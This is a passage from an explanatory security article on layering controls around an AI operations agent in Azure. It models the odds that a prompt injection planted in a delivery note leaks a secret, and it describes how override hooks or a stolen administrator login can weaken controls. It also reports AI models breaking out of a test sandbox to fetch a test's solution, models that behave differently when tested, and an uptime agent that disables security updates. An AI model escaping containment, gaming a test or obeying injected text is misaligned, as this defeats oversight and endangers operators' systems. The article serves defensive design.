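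Without action limits, the restart happens immediately, and an attacker could keep interrupting the shop by submitting a new note every few minutes. The database stays private unless an administrator lends the agent permission to change it. If one does, nothing else prevents the change, and the agent reopens the database as it did in Microsoft's staged outage.

### The seven threats

In the table below, "stops" means a layer removes the threat by itself, and "limits" means it blocks some forms of the threat or reduces the damage. The column for private endpoints assumes that the shop has also switched off public access.

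| Threat | Private endpoints | Outbound rules | Narrow roles | Sandbox and broker | Action limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider reaches a service over the internet | Stops | Does not address | Limits | Does not address | Limits |
| An attacker steals a credential | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Data contains malicious instructions | Does not address | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
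| The agent makes its own mistake | Does not address | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| A colleague borrows the agent's authority | Does not address | Does not address | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| An attacker compromises a package or tool server | Does not address | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| The provider's platform has a fault | Does not address | Does not address | Limits | Does not address | Does not address |

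Action limits help against outsiders because Azure Policy can prevent somebody from exposing a private service by accident.

Private endpoints and the broker each give only partial protection against credential theft. Private endpoints make a stolen database password useless to someone who can't reach the database, but a stolen Azure token works from anywhere. The broker protects the agent's credentials, but not a password typed into an engineer's laptop. Approval steps and tool rules apply inside the agent, so a thief who calls Azure directly avoids them but is still subject to checks at the resource.

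Private endpoints do almost nothing to prevent the agent's own mistakes. The agent is supposed to be on the private network, so an endpoint carries its mistaken database queries as well as its correct ones. A mistaken restart doesn't use the endpoint, because it goes through Azure's public management address. Outbound rules are more useful and would have blocked the upload in the text-recognition incident. The broker will add a credential to a mistaken restart, but keeping tokens out of the sandbox prevents mistakes like the one at PocketOS.

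Against a colleague who borrows the agent's authority, the broker helps only if the caller's role determines which credentials the broker may add, as in Microsoft's design. Action limits prevent the colleague from making unapproved changes, but not from asking the agent to summarise logs that the colleague has no right to open.

A compromised package can act while a permitted command runs. Tool rules check the command the agent issued, so they can miss what the package does. Azure Policy would still check any management request the package sends to Azure.

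The last row is mostly empty because the provider runs or enforces most of these controls. When CVE-2026-32173 exposed agent sessions to outsiders, no customer setting could fix the flaw. Narrow roles still count as a limit because they leave less data in a session to expose. A platform fault might also stop the agent during an outage, so the shop's engineers need to be able to diagnose and repair the shop without it.

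*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. The shop can't cut that connection itself, but it can use Microsoft's stop control and, if that fails, remove the agent's role assignments.

### When protection multiplies

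Suppose that an attacker wants the agent to leak a secret. The model has to obey the malicious text, a route out of the network has to be open, and the agent's identity has to be able to read the secret. With invented chances of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2, and if the three are independent, one attempt succeeds with a chance of

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005

That is one in 200, but an attacker can try repeatedly. The chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and an attacker could submit 200 delivery notes in an afternoon. *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026) reports that Azure SRE Agent handles tens of thousands of investigations a week across all its users. At that volume, even rare failures would probably happen somewhere.

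| Change to the shop's design | One attempt | 200 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 63% |
| A filter halves the chance that the model obeys | 0.0025 | 39% |
| The agent's identity loses permission to read the secret | 0 | 0% |

The filter helps, but an attacker can overcome it with more attempts. Removing the agent's permission to read the secret stops repeated attempts too, as long as the agent can't get the secret another way, such as by finding a copy in a log or using an administrator's permissions.

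#### Shared mistakes

Multiplying the three chances is correct only if the layers fail for separate reasons. Suppose that in a tenth of deployments, an engineer has copied the development settings into production, including unrestricted internet access and a broad role. In those deployments, a route is certainly open and the identity can certainly read the secret, so only the model's 0.05 remains. The average chance per attempt becomes

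0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0095

One mistake in a tenth of deployments has made those deployments ten times as risky, almost doubling the average risk across all deployments.

Microsoft writes that each layer of Azure SRE Agent "operates independently", so that a compromise in one does not spread to others. The separate services for credentials, commands and network traffic support that claim. The customer's settings are less independent. According to Microsoft, a customer's hook that returns "allow" overrides the tool rules, the default approval step and the run mode, so one careless line in a script can disable all three. Microsoft logs every override, so the customer can use the logs to find such a hook.

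Administrator accounts create a similar weakness. An SRE Agent Administrator can turn on the network bypass switches, create hooks, approve changes and lend the agent permissions. A stolen administrator login could therefore weaken three of the shop's four layers. The shop can reduce this risk by using Azure Policy to disable the switches and giving someone else control of that policy.

Additional routes out also help the attacker. If two independent routes each have a 0.5 chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 0.75. In the original example, that raises the chance per attempt from 0.005 to 0.0075. If a firewall blocks websites but allows name lookups, the attacker can still try to send data out through the lookups.

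#### Settings that stay the same

The 63 percent figure also assumes that attempts are independent. That is roughly true of a model, which may ignore a note one day and follow a similar one the next, but it describes a firewall poorly, because an open route stays open until somebody closes it.

Suppose instead that 0.5 is the share of companies with an open route and 0.2 is the share with an overly broad permission. If the two are independent, a tenth of companies have both weaknesses. An attacker who makes 200 attempts against one of those companies will almost certainly succeed, while the same attacks on the other companies always fail. The average chance of a leak falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent, but hardly any company faces a 10 percent risk. With the copied development settings included, 19 percent have both weaknesses.

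Testing is therefore more useful than estimating. An engineer who tries the forbidden routes and read operations can find out which group the shop belongs to and fix the settings before the first attack.

### How much autonomy?

In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, including the Australian Signals Directorate, jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access.

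The agencies consider it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably with existing tests, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested and the tests cover only some of the conditions an agent will meet. They add that failures can come from the way components interact, even if each one works alone, and that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. In one of their examples, which could easily involve an operations agent, an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Until tests and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

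For organisations, the limit in this advice looks more like a starting point than a permanent rule. Taken literally, it would rule out much of what companies buy Azure SRE Agent to do. Production logs that contain customers' delivery notes are sensitive, so even a read-only agent would exceed the limit. But the agencies also explain how to approve high-impact actions and increase an agent's autonomy in stages, which would be unnecessary if agents never went beyond low-risk work. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand as their assurance measures mature.

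In August 2026, Microsoft engineers argued for giving agents more autonomy, because a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system. Companies already let fallible people run production systems and contain their errors with limited identities, network boundaries and audit records. The engineers want similar limits for agents. Better models will make mistakes rarer, but will not reduce the damage when one happens. The engineers therefore propose enforcing the limits outside the agent's reach and allowing it more freedom within them.

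Both sides recommend several layers of control and want people to approve irreversible actions with serious consequences. They disagree about whether a company can trust those layers enough to let an agent change production by itself.

An incident at OpenAI supports the agencies' caution. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models broke out of their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. They then accessed systems at Hugging Face, the AI platform, to get the test's solution. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards against risky cyber activity, and an operations agent would not normally have a hacking task. Still, a boundary outside the models failed because it had a flaw they could find. According to Mascellino, the NCSC also warns that agents may find weaknesses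 in their own technical controls.

Microsoft's argument is convincing when an agent is investigating a problem. A sandbox, a credential broker and strict outbound rules limit many of the ways the agent could leak credentials or data, and ordinary software can enforce all three. The argument is weaker when the agent makes repairs, because catching a command that is authorised but wrong depends on Microsoft's risk scoring, which is unfinished.

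The agencies also want designers or operators, not the agent system, to decide when a person must approve an action. A risk score calculated for each action may not meet that condition, especially if a model calculates it. The shop could meet it with a fixed rule, such as letting the agent restart the staging application without approval if two health checks have failed and nobody has restarted it within the past hour. Ordinary software would check those facts, so a log line that misled the agent could not change the decision.

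### What the layers cost

Approval causes the most visible delay, as in the processor test Microsoft staged. Letting reads run without approval removes much of this delay at little risk, as long as the agent can't read secrets or send data to arbitrary places.

Upkeep is harder to see because it falls on several teams. Someone has to maintain the firewall's hostname list, the private DNS zones and the agent's roles, and repeat the tests after each change. Azure VNet mode also needs its own subnet in the agent's region. Microsoft notes that the Azure portal shows all of that subnet's addresses as available even while the agent uses them, so the network team can't use that figure to plan capacity. Microsoft normally charges for keeping an agent ready as well as for its work. In August 2026 it introduced a 30-day trial without the charge for keeping the agent ready (*Try Azure SRE Agent with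 no always-on charges*, 2026).

The layers can also make the agent worse at diagnosing outages. Outages often come from dependencies across computing, networking, storage and platform services, according to *From Toil to Trust* (siddhigupta, 2026), and an agent that can't read one of those areas may blame another. The team can log every refused read and blocked connection, then check after each incident whether the missing information would have changed the diagnosis. If so, the team can add one narrow read permission, which is safer than giving the agent a broad role after its first few incomplete investigations.

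For some jobs, the agent isn't worth these drawbacks. The agencies recommend considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including eliminating low-value work. If the shop only wants to restart an application that has stopped responding, a short script can do that, and instructions in a delivery note can't change what the script does.

### An order of adoption

The shop can add access in stages, so that each control is working before the agent depends on it:

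1. Set up logging, recovery and a way to stop the agent. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* recommends recording agents' actions from the start, because a team needs those records to decide when to allow more autonomy. The shop should also restore a backup and practise removing the agent's access.
2. Restrict the network before connecting real data. The shop has to choose a stricter mode than the default and test that forbidden connections fail.
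3. Run the agent in staging with read-only roles and invented customer data. This fits the agencies' description of low-risk, non-sensitive work. Engineers can plant harmless instructions in the logs to see whether the agent follows them.
4. Remove secrets and unnecessary customer text from the production logs, then give the agent read-only access to production. Engineers should write down their own diagnosis before they read the agent's, so that its explanation doesn't influence theirs.
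5. Add one reversible repair, such as restarting the web application, and require approval by setting its response plan to Review mode.
6. Let that repair run without approval in staging, and later in production, under fixed conditions and with a limit on how often it can run.

People should continue to handle deletions and changes to identity roles or the network boundary themselves, because a mistake in any of them can destroy data or weaken the controls that contain the agent's other mistakes.

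Before each increase in access, the shop can ask two questions from Microsoft's design reviews. Could the agent get the same effect through another tool that avoids the control? Does an operation reliably stop for a person when evidence is missing, old or ambiguous? The agent isn't ready for the next stage if the first answer is yes or the second is no.

The agencies also recommend withdrawing access when an agent's performance gets worse. The shop could return the agent to the previous stage after an unexplained action. It could also rerun its tests whenever the provider changes the model, because a new model may respond differently to the same poisoned log line.
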